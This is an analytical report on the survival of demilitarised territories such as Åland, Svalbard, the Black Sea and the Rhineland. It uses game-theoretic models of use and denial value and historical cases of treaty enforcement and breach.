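# Can demilitarised regimes survive when states need the territory for their own defence?

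## What a demilitarised regime is

States sometimes agree to keep armed forces, bases and fortifications out of a territory, a practice lawyers call demilitarisation. Examples include Antarctica, the Åland Islands between Finland and Sweden, and parts of Egypt's Sinai peninsula. Spiliopoulou Åkermark (2023), in *On Body and Soil*, traces the practice back to the Middle Ages and notes that it is most common on islands, though states have also demilitarised coasts, borders and, since 1959, regions beyond any state's jurisdiction.

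A demilitarisation agreement is easy to keep while nobody expects a war. When war looks likely, the state that owns the territory wants to defend it but has promised not to prepare to. Russia faced this conflict in the First World War. It had been obliged since 1856 to leave Åland unfortified, but it fortified the islands and ran operations against Germany from them. Hannikainen's *The Continued Validity of the Demilitarised and Neutralised Status* (1994) recounts that Russia explained this as a defensive measure to stop Germany from getting there first. The fear was not absurd, since Germany did occupy Åland in 1918.

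Whether a territory can stay demilitarised once a party needs it for its own defence probably depends on what kept soldiers out before then. Examining this question properly requires distinguishing several things that ordinary usage treats as one.

### Four terms

*Demilitarisation* is a binding duty to keep forces, bases or fortifications out of a defined territory. An annex to the 1947 peace treaty with Italy (UK Treaty Series, 1948) gives one of the fuller legal definitions. It prohibits military installations and fortifications, artificial obstacles, the permanent or temporary stationing of units, military training in any form and the production of war material. It allows internal security personnel, in numbers that fit internal tasks, with weapons that one person can carry and operate, such as rifles. This definition applied to Pantelleria, an Italian island between Sicily and Tunisia.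 Article 49 (copy at the National Library of New Zealand) gave Italy a year from the treaty's entry into force to demilitarise it, along with Lampedusa and its small neighbours, and Pianosa in the Adriatic.

Hannikainen's definition of demilitarisation is less strict than the Italian one. It prohibits fortifications and permanent military structures in the territory, but allows the sovereign to send in troops to defend it if an armed conflict breaks out. The Italian definition has no such exception, so the same deployment would be a breach under it.

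*Neutralisation* is a binding duty to keep a territory out of the fighting in wartime. For example, Article 6 of the *Convention Respecting the Non-Fortification and Neutralisation of the Aaland Islands* (UK Treaty Series, 1922), which ten states signed in 1921, makes Åland a neutral zone in war and bans any use of the islands, even indirect, for military operations. By 1921 Åland had been demilitarised for 65 years without being neutralised, so a territory can have one status without the other. Russia has accepted only the demilitarisation.

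A *buffer zone* is a strip of land that keeps two armies apart. After the ceasefire in Cyprus on 16 August 1974, the United Nations force on the island, UNFICYP, recorded where each army stood and drew lines between the forward positions. Neither side may make military moves beyond its own line. The ground in between is about 180 kilometres long and ranges in width from less than 20 metres in Nicosia to some 7 kilometres near the village of Athienou, according to UNFICYP's *Operations since 1974*.

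A demilitarised zone is not always a buffer zone, although people often use the terms interchangeably. "Buffer" refers to the purpose of separating hostile forces, whereas "demilitarised" refers to a duty not to militarise the territory. *Monitoring Demilitarised Zones in the Age of Uncrewed and AI Systems* (Bosack, 2026), by a former official of the commission that supervises the Korean armistice, describes demilitarised zones as designated buffer zones. The Korean zone, 240 kilometres long and 4 kilometres wide, is both. Pantelleria, however, was demilitarised with no hostile army on either side of it. Cyprus has a buffer zone but no formal ceasefire agreement, so what counts as a violation there depends on the positions that UNFICYP recorded in 1974 and on local understandings since.

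A *demilitarised regime* is everything that keeps a territory demilitarised: the rules, any inspections and guarantees, and what the parties actually do. In the Arctic archipelago of Svalbard, for example, the 1920 treaty confirmed Norway's title to the islands, and in return Norway may not build a naval base or fortification there or let anyone else build one. Svalbard came under NATO command when Norway later joined the alliance, yet the restrictions continued in practice. According to Tiilikainen's *Åland in European security policy*, Norway knew that the slightest attempt to alter the islands' status would meet violent protest from Russia. NATO's practice and the expected protest are as much a part of the regime as the treaty text.

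### Who carries the duty and who could break it

Demilitarised territories differ in who promised to keep them demilitarised, and therefore in whose change of mind would end that status. The table sorts them into four kinds.

| Kind of zone | Who carries the duty | Who could break the rule | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed on a defeated state | The loser | The loser, once it recovers | Rhineland (1919); Pantelleria and Lampedusa (1947) |
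| Shared along a ceasefire line | Both former enemies | Either of them | Korea (1953); Cyprus (1974); Sinai (1979) |
| Islands and straits that one state owns and has promised to many | The owner, sometimes the other parties too | The owner, or an invader | Svalbard (1920); Åland (1921); Turkish Straits (1923) |
| Areas under no agreed sovereignty | Every party | Any party able to get there | Antarctica (1959); the Moon and other celestial bodies (1967) |

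A defeated state usually cannot release itself from a demilitarised zone imposed on it. Article 46 of the Italian treaty (National Library of New Zealand copy) kept the military clauses in force until Italy and the Allies agreed to change them or, once Italy had joined the United Nations, until Italy and the Security Council did.

When a demilitarised territory belongs to one state, that state is often the most likely to violate the regime. Treaties demilitarised several Greek islands, including Corfu, Chios and Limnos, and Tiilikainen observes that NATO's leadership and Greece's allies have respected that status better than Greece has. NATO avoided including Limnos in its exercises, and Greece protested.

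In areas without an agreed owner, the duties can be uneven. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids bases, fortifications, weapons tests and manoeuvres on the Moon, though soldiers may do scientific research there. In orbit around the Earth, it bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. The Seabed Treaty, in force since 1972, bans only the same kinds of weapons on the ocean floor, so neither orbit nor the ocean floor is demilitarised in the sense that Pantelleria was.

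The kinds also overlap, and a regime can move from one to another. Britain and France imposed Åland's original rule on Russia after the Crimean War, so in 1856 the islands belonged in the top row of the table. The 1921 convention moved them to the third row. A zone along a ceasefire line may become a settled frontier. The sorting is useful mainly because it helps identify the party whose later need could bring the arrangement down.

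### Finding out, and doing something about it

*Verification* means finding out whether the parties are keeping the rules, and *enforcement* means acting when one of them is not. A regime can have plenty of one and almost none of the other, though discussions of arms control tend to group both under "strong monitoring".

The regime in Cyprus relies heavily on verification. UNFICYP watches the ceasefire lines from observation posts and patrols, using high-powered binoculars and night observation devices, along a track that runs the length of the zone. Each side worries about the strength of the other's forces, but they did not agree to the inspections UNFICYP proposed, so it can verify only what it can observe overtly. The mission has a little over 800 troops and about 60 police officers and, by its own account, deals with hundreds of incidents a year. A force of that size can separate two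 patrols that are shouting at each other, but it could not repel an army.

The Åland convention of 1921, by contrast, made no provision for inspectors but set out a careful procedure for responding to a violation. The parties were to bring the matter to the Council of the League of Nations, the predecessor of the United Nations, and help carry out whatever the Council decided. The accused state could not block a decision with its vote. If the Council still failed to reach unanimity, each party could take any measure that two thirds of the Council recommended. This made the League the *guarantor*, the body that had promised to act if someone broke the regime. The islands had nothing like an inspector until 1940, when Finland signed a separate treaty letting the Soviet Union open a consulate there with the right to monitor their status. By then the League was no longer an effective guarantor.

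Verification without an enforcement clause is still useful if the other parties can act on their own on what they learn. An enforcement clause is less useful if nobody verifies compliance, because the guarantor may not find out about a fortress until its guns are in place.

### Why states want such zones, and why they distrust them

Much of the appeal of demilitarisation comes from the *security dilemma*, in which one state's defensive measures make another less safe and provoke it to arm. Suppose two states face each other across a strait with an island in the middle. One of them fears invasion and puts a battery of anti-ship missiles on the island. The same missiles could be used to close the strait, so the other state builds its own battery or plans to seize the island early in any war. Both states have now spent money and become less safe, even if neither wanted a war.

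Bosack describes the same spiral in zones between former enemies. Militaries that have fought each other see more risk in complacency than in wrongly assuming hostile intent. If one side brings in drones only to monitor the zone, the other feels compelled to bring in its own, often in greater numbers. A ban on all military equipment stops this spiral because any missile battery is a breach, so neither side has to guess its purpose.

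The distrust comes from the *commitment problem*, in which a deal that both sides prefer to conflict fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. Suppose a state that has just lost a war promises to keep its army out of a border province. Fifteen years later it has a new army and a new government, and it has more to lose by keeping the promise. The winner can foresee this at the peace conference, so it may decide to occupy the province instead, even if the loser is sincere. Both countries would have been better off with a promise that could be relied on.

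In *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, a doctoral thesis on agreements since the First World War, Lippert (2025) finds that settlements between victor and loser are comparatively easy to reach because the loser has little bargaining power. But the loser may not stay satisfied, especially if its strength grows relative to the victor's. He notes that Germany accepted its limits after 1918 believing that the Allies would reduce their own arms to a comparable level.

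Keeping troops out of a territory makes the commitment problem worse in one respect. The first state to move in may gain a position that is hard to reverse, so even a state that does not want to break the rule has a reason to move first if it suspects its rival will. Russia explained its actions on Åland in roughly this way.

### Three explanations for why the rules hold

One explanation is *outside enforcement*, in which the parties comply because guarantors would punish or reverse a breach. If so, a regime should be at risk once its guarantors lose the will or the means to act. Åland doesn't fit the simple form of this view well. The United Nations never took over the League's role there, yet Hannikainen reported in 1994 that no state had questioned the islands' status since the League dissolved.

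*Mutual retaliation* needs no guarantor, because each party complies in the expectation that the others would answer a breach with forces or harm of their own. Lippert takes from the political scientist James Fearon the condition that states must care enough about the future, and expect to keep dealing with one another, "for the threat of retaliation to deter cheating". This should work best where each side can see what the other is doing and respond quickly, and badly where a single move would decide the outcome.

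A demilitarised regime may last simply because the territory has *low military value*. Perhaps no state wanted to put forces there, and the treaty only recorded that existing lack of interest. Such a regime would look very robust until a new weapon or a new enemy made the territory useful, and would then have nothing to support it.

When a regime is undisturbed, all three explanations fit equally well. Lippert remarks that few people discuss the Spitsbergen and Åland treaties because there is so little to discuss. That silence could mean that deterrence works or that nobody is tempted. States also choose which territories to demilitarise, and they presumably find it easier to give up ground they do not much need, so a long list of undisturbed zones is weaker evidence than it seems that such regimes can survive. Telling the explanations apart requires cases in which a party came to want the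 territory badly.

Spiliopoulou Åkermark argues that territorial regimes have failed because the actors did not keep their agreements, and that the idea itself was sound. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why actors would keep such agreements.

### What counts as survival

In this report, a demilitarised regime survives if the territory returns to demilitarised status after the war or crisis, and fails if the fortifications become permanent. Temporary defence does not count as failure, because otherwise almost any zone touched by a major war would have failed by definition.

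By this standard, Spitsbergen and Åland both survived the Second World War. Lippert records that both were remilitarised during the war and returned to their former status afterwards. He also says that the treaties permitted the remilitarisation, which is more doubtful. Hannikainen cites three scholars who think that Finland's fortifications on Åland went beyond its rights, and Tiilikainen reads the Spitsbergen treaty as ruling out any military use of the islands. But a regime can survive a breach, so both count as survivors whether or not the treaties permitted remilitarisation.

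Lippert measures success differently, by whether the main rivals went to war over the issues that the agreement was meant to settle. He counts roughly fifteen years without such a war as a partial success. That is a reasonable test of whether arms control keeps the peace, but demilitarisation can end while the peace holds. He finds relatively little drama in the history of the Turkish Straits, and there was no war over them. Yet the Montreux Convention of 1936 let Turkey put its forces back, so the demilitarisation of the Straits ended that year, lawfully and peacefully.

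No verdict of survival is final. Norway could still fortify Svalbard, as Lippert points out. The verdict also fits Åland awkwardly. The islands, too, came out of the First World War demilitarised, so strictly speaking the regime of 1856 survived Russia's breach. But Russia had lost the islands by then, and Finland, their new sovereign, demolished the fortifications with Sweden in 1919.

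## What it means to need territory for defence

Russia kept soldiers on Åland during the First World War both to attack Germany and to keep German forces off the islands. People would ordinarily call both purposes defence. An agreement that keeps all forces off the islands serves only the second purpose, because it protects Russia from a German base there but also rules out a Russian one. Russia's need for Åland could therefore be a reason to keep the islands demilitarised or to end demilitarisation, depending on which purpose is meant.

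### Use value and denial value

The *use value* of a territory (u) is what a state gains by placing its own forces there. The *denial value* (d) is the harm it avoids when its rival places no forces there. A state can have a large d and no u if it has no plans for the territory but would be in trouble if its rival moved in.

Britain's interest in Afghanistan around 1900 was largely of this kind. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, quotes the British statesman Arthur Balfour on the country's "non-conducting" qualities. Afghanistan had few roads and no railways, so Russia could not use its larger army effectively against British India. Britain could leave Afghanistan unoccupied as long as Russia built no railways there. Russia valued buffers for the same reason and some years later sought assurances that Britain would not build threatening railways in its part of Persia.

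### One island, two states

Suppose two states, A and B, face the same empty island. Each decides once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to fortify part of it at a cost c. The payoffs in the table are relative to an empty island, which counts as 0. The last column uses the invented values u = 4, c = 1 and d = 6.

| What happens | Payoff to A | Payoff to B | Example (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
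| Neither fortifies | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only A fortifies | u − c | −d | 3, −6 |
| Only B fortifies | −d | u − c | −6, 3 |
| Both fortify | u − c − d | u − c − d | −3, −3 |

If B abstains, A gets 3 by fortifying and 0 by abstaining. If B fortifies, A gets −3 by fortifying and −6 by abstaining. Fortifying leaves A 3 better off in both cases, and B can reason the same way. Both therefore fortify and get −3, although each would have got 0 if both had abstained. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. More generally, each state gains by fortifying whenever u exceeds c, and both are better off if both abstain as long as d exceeds u − c.

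The denial value does not affect the temptation, because A's garrison does not protect it from B's guns. If d rises from 6 to 10, the temptation stays at 3, but each state's payoff when both fortify falls from −3 to −7, so both have more reason to want a ban and pay for inspections. If u rises from 4 to 8 instead, with d still at 6, the temptation grows to 7 and each state gets 1 when both fortify, which is better than leaving the island empty. The regime therefore benefits when states have a stronger need to keep the rival out, but is undermined when they have a stronger need to station their own forces there.

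That support is only potential if the game is played once, because each state still does better by fortifying. It becomes effective if an outside party enforces demilitarisation, or if the game repeats and states can retaliate against each other.

### When keeping the rival out means going in

The table also assumes that the island has room for two garrisons. If it has room for only one, the denial value becomes a reason to land first.

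A state that would use a garrison only to keep the rival away has u = 0, and in the table it would have no temptation to fortify. But if the first to land holds the island, the state loses 1 for certain if it lands, and loses 6 if it waits and the rival arrives. It should therefore land as soon as it thinks the chance of the rival arriving is above one in six. In general the threshold is (c − u)/d, so if d were 12, it would fall to one in twelve. A larger denial value in this case makes the state quicker to break the rule.

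Russia's explanation for fortifying Åland and the record of buffer states, which lie between two rivals, both fit this version better than the table. According to *State Death in the International System* (Fazal 2004), buffer states are particularly likely to cease to exist through coercion, because each rival fears that the other will conquer the buffer and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. Buffer states are whole countries with their own governments, so they are only loosely comparable to an empty island, but the rivals' fear is the same in both cases.

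How common such races are should depend on how much damage fighting does and how large an advantage the first mover gains. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (2019), Baliga and Sjöström analyse a bargaining game in which two states can challenge the status quo. When conflict does little damage and the first mover has a large advantage, each state becomes more inclined to challenge the more it expects the other to. Otherwise, expecting a challenge makes each state more cautious. The need to keep a rival out therefore gives a state reason to support a demilitarised regime only while it trusts the regime to do so.

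### What makes one side's defences threatening

The size of d depends on what the rival's forces could do from the island. Jervis sees the essence of defence as keeping the other side out of one's territory, so a purely defensive weapon can do this but cannot enter the enemy's territory. Fixed guns that cover only the beaches are close to purely defensive. They give their owner some u and impose a very small d on the state across the water. Long-range missiles on the same site would also protect the beaches but would impose a large d.

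According to Jervis, the strength of the security dilemma depends on whether defensive forces can be told apart from offensive ones and whether attack or defence has the advantage. When defence has the advantage, fortifying adds more to the owner's safety than it takes from the rival's. If d is only 2 in the invented example, two garrisons leave each state with 1, and a ban isn't worth having. Demilitarisation is worth most where attack has the advantage, which is also where a state has the least time to recover if the other side cheats.

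Fortifications can threaten other states even though they cannot invade, because they free their owner's army for use elsewhere. Jervis cites Churchill's account of a remark by the German foreign minister in 1936, the year German troops returned to the Rhineland. The minister expected the countries of Central Europe to rethink their foreign policies once Germany had fortified its western border and France could not get in. France could protect its allies in Eastern Europe only by attacking Germany from the west, so the denial value of an unfortified border was high for those allies.

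### Standing needs, emergency needs and substitutes

A *standing need* exists in peacetime, as when a state wants an island radar station to watch the approaches to its coast every day. An *emergency need* arises only when war is close or has begun, so a regime that faces only this kind of need may last for decades before ending within a week.

Whether an emergency need calls for peacetime fortification depends on how quickly a state can put up defences. If troops with portable weapons can hold the place, the owner can leave it empty until there is some warning, which Hannikainen's definition of demilitarisation would allow. If the defences take two years to build, the emergency need is in practice a standing need. Jervis thinks demilitarised zones along borders are rarely deep enough to provide more than warning, but a state with only an emergency need may want little more than that.

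States also differ in how long they can safely wait. Jervis points out that after the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could let an aggressor reveal its intentions and still stop it in time. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, would by then have been in grave danger. The same demilitarised strip on the border would have been a much larger risk for Austria than for Britain.

In an emergency both sides may want to arrive first. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) shows that no peaceful settlement will hold if striking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as a share of what is at stake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A wins 60% of the time if it seizes the island first and 40% of the time if B does. If each side's costs are 5% of the stake, the 20-point gap exceeds the combined costs of 10, so under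 any settlement at least one side will want to attack. If each side's costs are 15%, a settlement can hold.

Fearon doubts that the extreme case is common. European leaders in July 1914 apparently held extreme views about the value of striking first, but he finds none who thought one side would attack regardless of how the diplomatic issues were resolved. He thinks first-strike advantages more often narrow the range of workable settlements, which makes other causes of war more dangerous.

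Forces based elsewhere could meet some of the claimed needs for territory. The u in the table should therefore count only what a garrison adds to what the state can already do from its own coast. If mainland missiles deliver 3 of the 4 units that an island battery would provide, the battery adds only 1, which is no more than it costs, so the state is no longer tempted to install it. Jervis notes that states are less tempted to exploit others when they see other ways of reaching their goals. However, longer ranges also reduce d, because keeping the island empty offers little protection if the rival can do the same damage from its own coast.

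The naval agreements of 1922 between the United States and Japan show how negotiators can sort territories by these values. The United States could not defend the Philippines without leaving Japan unable to protect its home islands. According to Jervis, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands but refused to discuss Hawaii, on the ground that defences there posed no threat to Japan. Hawaii had a high use value for its owner and a low denial value for the rival, so leaving it out did little to weaken the agreement.

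By 1941 the agreements had lapsed and Japan wanted Malaya and the Dutch East Indies. An invulnerable American base in the Philippines could have cut the shipping between Japan and those territories. Japan's growing aims, rather than any change in the islands, had raised the denial value of the Philippines.

### Territory that changes later bargains

So far the island's value has been assumed to be fixed, but holding a strategic position can also change what a state can demand later. Fearon gives the example of the Golan Heights, the high ground between Israel and Syria. Both sides might prefer some division of territory to a war, but whoever receives the heights can use them to extract more later and cannot credibly promise not to. The other side may then choose to fight rather than make even a small concession.

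The Winter War of 1939 may have begun over some tiny Finnish islands in the Gulf of Finland. Stalin wanted them and seems to have thought they were necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they did not trust him to stop there. A reliable promise to keep the islands empty could in principle have satisfied Stalin if his concern was that another power might use them, but not if he wanted Soviet guns there.

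Fearon (1997), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, developed the argument into a formal model. As Powell (2006) recounts in *War as a Commitment Problem*, the states in this model never fight if each small piece of land changes the odds of victory only slightly. The stronger side takes the land piece by piece, and the weaker side would do no better by resisting at any step. War requires a piece of land that changes the odds sharply, as a mountain pass or a ridge might.

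In the original model, any jump in the odds, however small, could lead to war if the states cared enough about the future. Powell shows that this result depends on treating the losses from war as a one-off. If war instead destroys a fixed share of the territory's benefits, war is certain only when the jump is at least as large as the share destroyed divided by the share left. The odds must shift by about 11 percentage points if war destroys a tenth of the benefits, and by 25 if it destroys a fifth. Powell considers jumps on this scale less plausible. An ordinary hill or islet is therefore probably not enough to cause a war between states that understand each other's position.

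Demilitarisation can help here because it separates ownership from military advantage. A state could cede or keep a ridge without either side placing guns on it. Fearon notes that a state whose power is rising may want to limit its own strength to avoid being attacked. But demilitarisation only postpones the jump in military power, because the first army to occupy the ridge would still gain the full advantage. Powell makes a similar point about attacks in general: a state that keeps bargaining when it could strike gives its adversary the chance to strike first, which amounts to a shift of power towards the adversary.

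### Mistaken and exaggerated needs

All this assumes that governments know which need they have, and there is evidence that they often don't. In March 1903 W. G. Nicholson wrote a British army memorandum, reprinted by Jervis, on building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. He argued that Britain would gain a "considerable defensive advantage" if only it built one, that Russia would gain a "considerable offensive advantage" if only Russia did, and that if both did, the advantages would cancel out and the money would be wasted. He concluded that Britain should build. Nicholson called the same railway defensive or offensive depending on who owned it and, as Jervis observes, never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build. Balfour wrote his memorandum on the benefits of an Afghanistan without railways the following month.

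Delegates to the disarmament talks between the world wars argued over the same difficulty. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga said that whether a weapon is offensive depends on which end of it one is looking at. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that practical people could still recognise clearly offensive and clearly defensive weapons without a precise line between them.

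Simon's answer works for territory too, since the two needs lead to different preferences. A state that only wants its rival kept out can accept a reliable, inspected ban on everyone's forces, while a state that wants a base there would lose by it. Offering a ban therefore partly tests which need a state has, although the first kind of state may refuse because it distrusts the inspections, and the second may accept while it waits for a better moment to move in. The test can also be risky for the state that goes first. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when offensive and defensive forces differ and neither has the advantage.

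Exaggeration is harder to deal with, because a government acts on its own estimate of u. Analysts disagree about the value of u even for well-studied islands, as they did over Åland and Svalbard in 2026, and military staffs tend to find new needs. Balfour complained that about every five years he discovered another region Britain had to guard because it protected the gateways of India, and that the gateways kept moving further from India.

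A government may also gain from a conflict that harms its country. Powell models a ruling faction that is more likely to stay in power if it fights and wins. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries can split a province equally or fight for all of it with even chances, destroying a tenth of its value. Each country then expects 0.45 from war and 0.5 from peace. The ruling party takes four fifths of its country's share if it stays in office and one fifth if it loses office. It expects a 50% chance of staying in office if it settles and an 80% chance if it wins a war. Settling is therefore worth 0.25 to the party, and war about 0.31. The other country would give up as much as 0.55 of the province to avoid fighting, but that would be worth less than 0.28 to the party, so the party would still prefer war. A party with the same incentives might fortify an island that its own generals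 considered useless.

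## Enforcement by outside powers

A state that would gain from fortifying a demilitarised island may still hold back if other powers would impose a greater loss. Britain, France and Austria made such a promise for the Black Sea in 1856, as did Britain and Italy for the Rhineland in 1925. Both zones lasted about fifteen years and ended without fighting.

### What a guarantee needs

Outside enforcement works only if the guarantors can detect a breach, can reverse or punish it, and would rather do so than tolerate it. The restricted state must also believe all of this, because even a sincere threat won't deter a government that thinks it is a bluff.

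A state keeps the rule only if its expected loss from remilitarising is at least as large as its gain, or q × F ≥ V. Here V is what remilitarising is worth to the state, F is what it loses if the guarantors act, and q is its own estimate of the chance that they will. In the island example V was u − c, but it can also include prestige.

Suppose, for illustration, that F is 30. If V is 10, a one-in-three chance of action is enough to deter. If V rises to 20, the chance must be two in three. Once V passes 30, even certain action would not deter. V can double within weeks when war threatens, while guarantors may need years to build the forces that would raise F by as much.

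If the guarantors drive the troops out, F includes the loss of the position. If they do only that, the state ends up roughly where it started, so F is about equal to V and only near-certain action would deter it. To deter the state when action is less likely, the guarantors have to add a penalty, such as an occupation or a wider war.

The value of q depends on whether guarantors expect to lose more from a breach than from reversing it. Suppose a breach would reduce a guarantor's future security by 8 units. The guarantor should act if it can expel a small force at a loss of 5, but not if it believes the force is large and that it must mobilise its whole army at a loss of 15. Where there are several guarantors, each may also wait for another to act.

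The state also chooses when to remilitarise the territory, so a guarantee has to be credible every year. If there is a 5% chance each year that the guarantors will be too busy or too divided to act, the chance of at least one such year in fifteen is about 54%.

### The Black Sea, 1856 to 1871

The treaty that ended the Crimean War closed the Black Sea to the warships of every nation "in perpetuity". Article XI allowed Russia and Turkey only a few small gunboats to serve their coasts, according to the text Lord Cairns read to the House of Lords in 1871 (recorded in Hansard, the record of the British Parliament). In Article XIII, the two countries promised to keep no naval arsenals on their Black Sea coasts. The treaty called this neutralisation, but this report classes it as demilitarisation because the ban applied in peacetime.

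Britain and France had made heavy sacrifices for these clauses. Peace talks at Vienna in 1855 broke down over how to reduce Russian naval power in the Black Sea, and the war went on. Cairns recalled that the negotiators had considered letting Russia keep a fleet while the other powers kept fleets of equal size. Lord Clarendon, the British foreign secretary, objected that this would mean constant preparation for war. He rejected a version of mutual retaliation in favour of a ban that outside powers would enforce.

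The guarantee followed on 15 April 1856. In the text printed by The Spectator, Britain, France and Austria agreed to treat any breach of the peace treaty as a ground for war and to settle with Turkey which measures were necessary.

On 31 October 1870, while Prussian armies were besieging Paris, the Russian foreign minister, Prince Gorchakov, signed a circular declaring that Russia no longer considered itself bound by the Black Sea clauses. His reason, as translated in The Times' *The Treaty of 1856* (1870), was defensive. Russia had disarmed in the Black Sea, but Turkey could keep any number of warships in the Aegean and the Straits, and Britain and France could gather squadrons in the Mediterranean. The rules closed the Straits to warships only in peacetime, so in a war even a weaker state with some naval forces could attack Russia's southern coast.

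This was a fair description of the map, but Russia's conduct suggests that coastal defence was not its main concern. *The End of the Crimean System* (Mosse, 1961) reports that a senior Russian official had told the Prussian minister that Russia was unlikely to refortify Sevastopol or keep a strong squadron in the Black Sea, and would be content to recover its sovereign rights and remove the stain of 1856. When Russia went to war with Turkey in 1877, it still had almost no battle fleet in the Black Sea. V in 1870 therefore seems to have been mostly prestige.

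The guarantee had weakened far more than Russia's military need had grown. France could not help, and Bismarck, the Prussian chancellor, had promised Russia his support, though he would have preferred Gorchakov to wait a few weeks until France was beaten. F had probably fallen too. In the Commons debate of 30 March 1871 (reported in Hansard), a member who had been in St Petersburg that winter quoted a Russian official newspaper that credited the outcome to firm language and to the knowledge that Russia was far stronger than it had been in the Crimean War.

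Russia had announced the breach itself, so the guarantors did not need to detect it. But Russia had built no ships or arsenals for them to destroy. Disraeli, who led the opposition, argued in a debate recorded by Hansard that Russia had broken the treaty only in theory. He thought that even a government unwilling to resist did not need to act until Russia put its policy into practice. Waiting would at least have shown whether Russia intended to build a fleet or only wanted the right to have one.

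The powers' willingness to enforce the clauses was the premise that clearly failed. William Gladstone, by then prime minister, told Parliament that Britain would have had no support from the other powers. Mosse calls this an attempt to mislead the House, because Austria, Turkey, France and Italy had all said they were ready to follow a British lead. But few of them wanted a war. Turkey, which the clauses were supposed to protect, hoped to avoid a rupture if it could do so without losing too much face. Britain was also unready for war. Lord Granville, the foreign secretary, passed on to Gladstone a warning that Dover Castle could not then resist a single ironclad.

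Whether Russia believed the threat is less clear. Granville had sent Odo Russell, an official, to Bismarck's headquarters at Versailles. Russell reported in November that he had shown Bismarck that, as the question stood, Britain would have to fight Russia with or without allies. Gladstone told the Commons the following February that the government had not instructed Russell to use that argument, and in private he complained that the argument had no foundation. Granville, however, feared that Britain's whole success had depended on the belief that it would go to war, and he did not want to reassure anyone.

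Bismarck proposed a conference, which met in London in January 1871. There Russia signed a declaration that no state may release itself from a treaty without the consent of the other parties. On 13 March the powers signed a new treaty that abolished the Black Sea clauses, as Granville told the Lords the same day (Hansard). In return, the Sultan gained more freedom to admit friendly warships through the Straits in peacetime. Russia therefore got everything it had asked for in practice, although it had to accept the principle that treaty changes require consent.

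Gladstone defended this outcome by insisting that any danger of war had come from Russia's claim that it could cancel a treaty alone, and that the ban on warships was a separate matter. By his account, q, the chance that Britain would fight for the ban itself, was close to zero once Russia agreed to ask for the change.

The same peace settlement obliged Russia to leave the Åland Islands unfortified. France was no more able to enforce this rule in the Baltic than the one in the Black Sea, and Britain was no more willing to fight over it, yet Russia did not renounce the Åland rule in its circular. A demilitarisation rule can therefore outlast its guarantee if the state bound by it has no strong wish to break it.

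### The Rhineland, 1919 to 1936

The Treaty of Versailles imposed a stricter regime on Germany. Articles 42 and 43 banned fortifications and even the temporary presence of troops west of the Rhine and within 50 kilometres east of it. Article 44 classed any violation as a hostile act. In the Locarno treaties of 1925, Germany accepted the zone voluntarily, and Britain and Italy promised to help France and Belgium against a "flagrant" breach and to help Germany if France attacked. Each guarantor could judge for itself whether a breach called for immediate action, so the promise was looser than that of 1856.

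The historian Gerhard Weinberg regarded the demilitarised Rhineland as the most important single guarantee of peace in Europe, because Germany could not attack France's eastern allies without exposing itself to a French invasion. V therefore depended heavily on German intentions. Sending troops in would have given a government that meant to stay at peace some security and a good deal of pride, but a government that planned to expand eastwards could hardly do without a defended western border.

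France did enforce the zone once. In the spring of 1920 the German government sent troops into the Ruhr, part of which lay inside the zone, to put down a workers' uprising. On 6 April French forces occupied Frankfurt, Darmstadt and three smaller towns. France promised to leave once the extra German troops did, and it withdrew on 17 May. The threat of enforcement had not deterred Germany, presumably because a government facing an armed revolt had a very large V. Enforcement still restored the zone within six weeks.

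France could act quickly in 1920 because its army was already on the Rhine. After the last Allied soldiers left in June 1930, five years ahead of schedule, France could respond to a breach only by invading. It had also begun to build the Maginot Line, a belt of fortifications along its own border. The line made France safer if German troops returned to the Rhineland, so France had less to lose by tolerating a breach. Its eastern allies had the most to lose, and they could not reverse a breach themselves.

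Officers and diplomats in Berlin generally thought that Germany could not remilitarise before 1937, so the guarantee still had some effect on them. Hitler also knew that a neighbour's threat could be real. When Austrian Nazis murdered their country's chancellor in July 1934, Mussolini moved several divisions to the Brenner Pass on the Austrian border, and Hitler abandoned the attempt to take over Austria. By early 1936, however, Italy was fighting in Abyssinia, and Britain and France were supporting League of Nations sanctions against it, so Italy, one of the two outside guarantors, had in effect dropped out, as France had in 1870.

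German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland on 7 March 1936. Hitler justified this by claiming that the mutual assistance pact between France and the Soviet Union, which the French Chamber of Deputies had approved nine days earlier, was incompatible with the Locarno treaties. Historians usually treat this claim as a pretext, since the German defence minister had ordered plans for remilitarisation in 1933, two years before France signed the pact.

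Historians estimate that about 20,000 German soldiers took part in remilitarising the Rhineland in 1936, or more than 30,000 men if armed police are included. Only about 3,000 went on beyond the Rhine towards the western borders. France saw the breach at once, but its intelligence service also counted Nazi paramilitaries and arrived at 295,000, so France greatly overestimated what it would take to reverse the breach.

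General Maurin, the French war minister, advised against a limited response and wanted either general mobilisation or no action. He had long argued that it would be madness to go on the offensive after spending so much on the Maginot Line. General mobilisation was expensive and risked a full war, and a French election was only weeks away. His advice put the cabinet in a position like that of the guarantor who believes that acting will take 15 when 5 might be enough.

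Britain was even less willing to fight. Its governments had refused to hold military talks on carrying out the Locarno guarantee, and when they began to rearm in 1934, they gave the army the lowest priority for funding. Many Britons also saw little wrong with Germany stationing soldiers on its own territory. Later that month, the Council of the League found Germany in breach of its treaties but took no action that would have removed the troops.

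After war broke out in 1939, many commentators held that a firm French move in 1936 would have wrecked Hitler's plans. Hitler reportedly said later that his troops would have had to retreat. Other historians think they would have fought as they fell back, because their orders apparently provided for this. There is little evidence that the German generals were preparing to overthrow Hitler if he failed. Recent historians mostly stress that the public and the political elite in Britain and France strongly opposed intervention, and that neither country had a force ready to go in.

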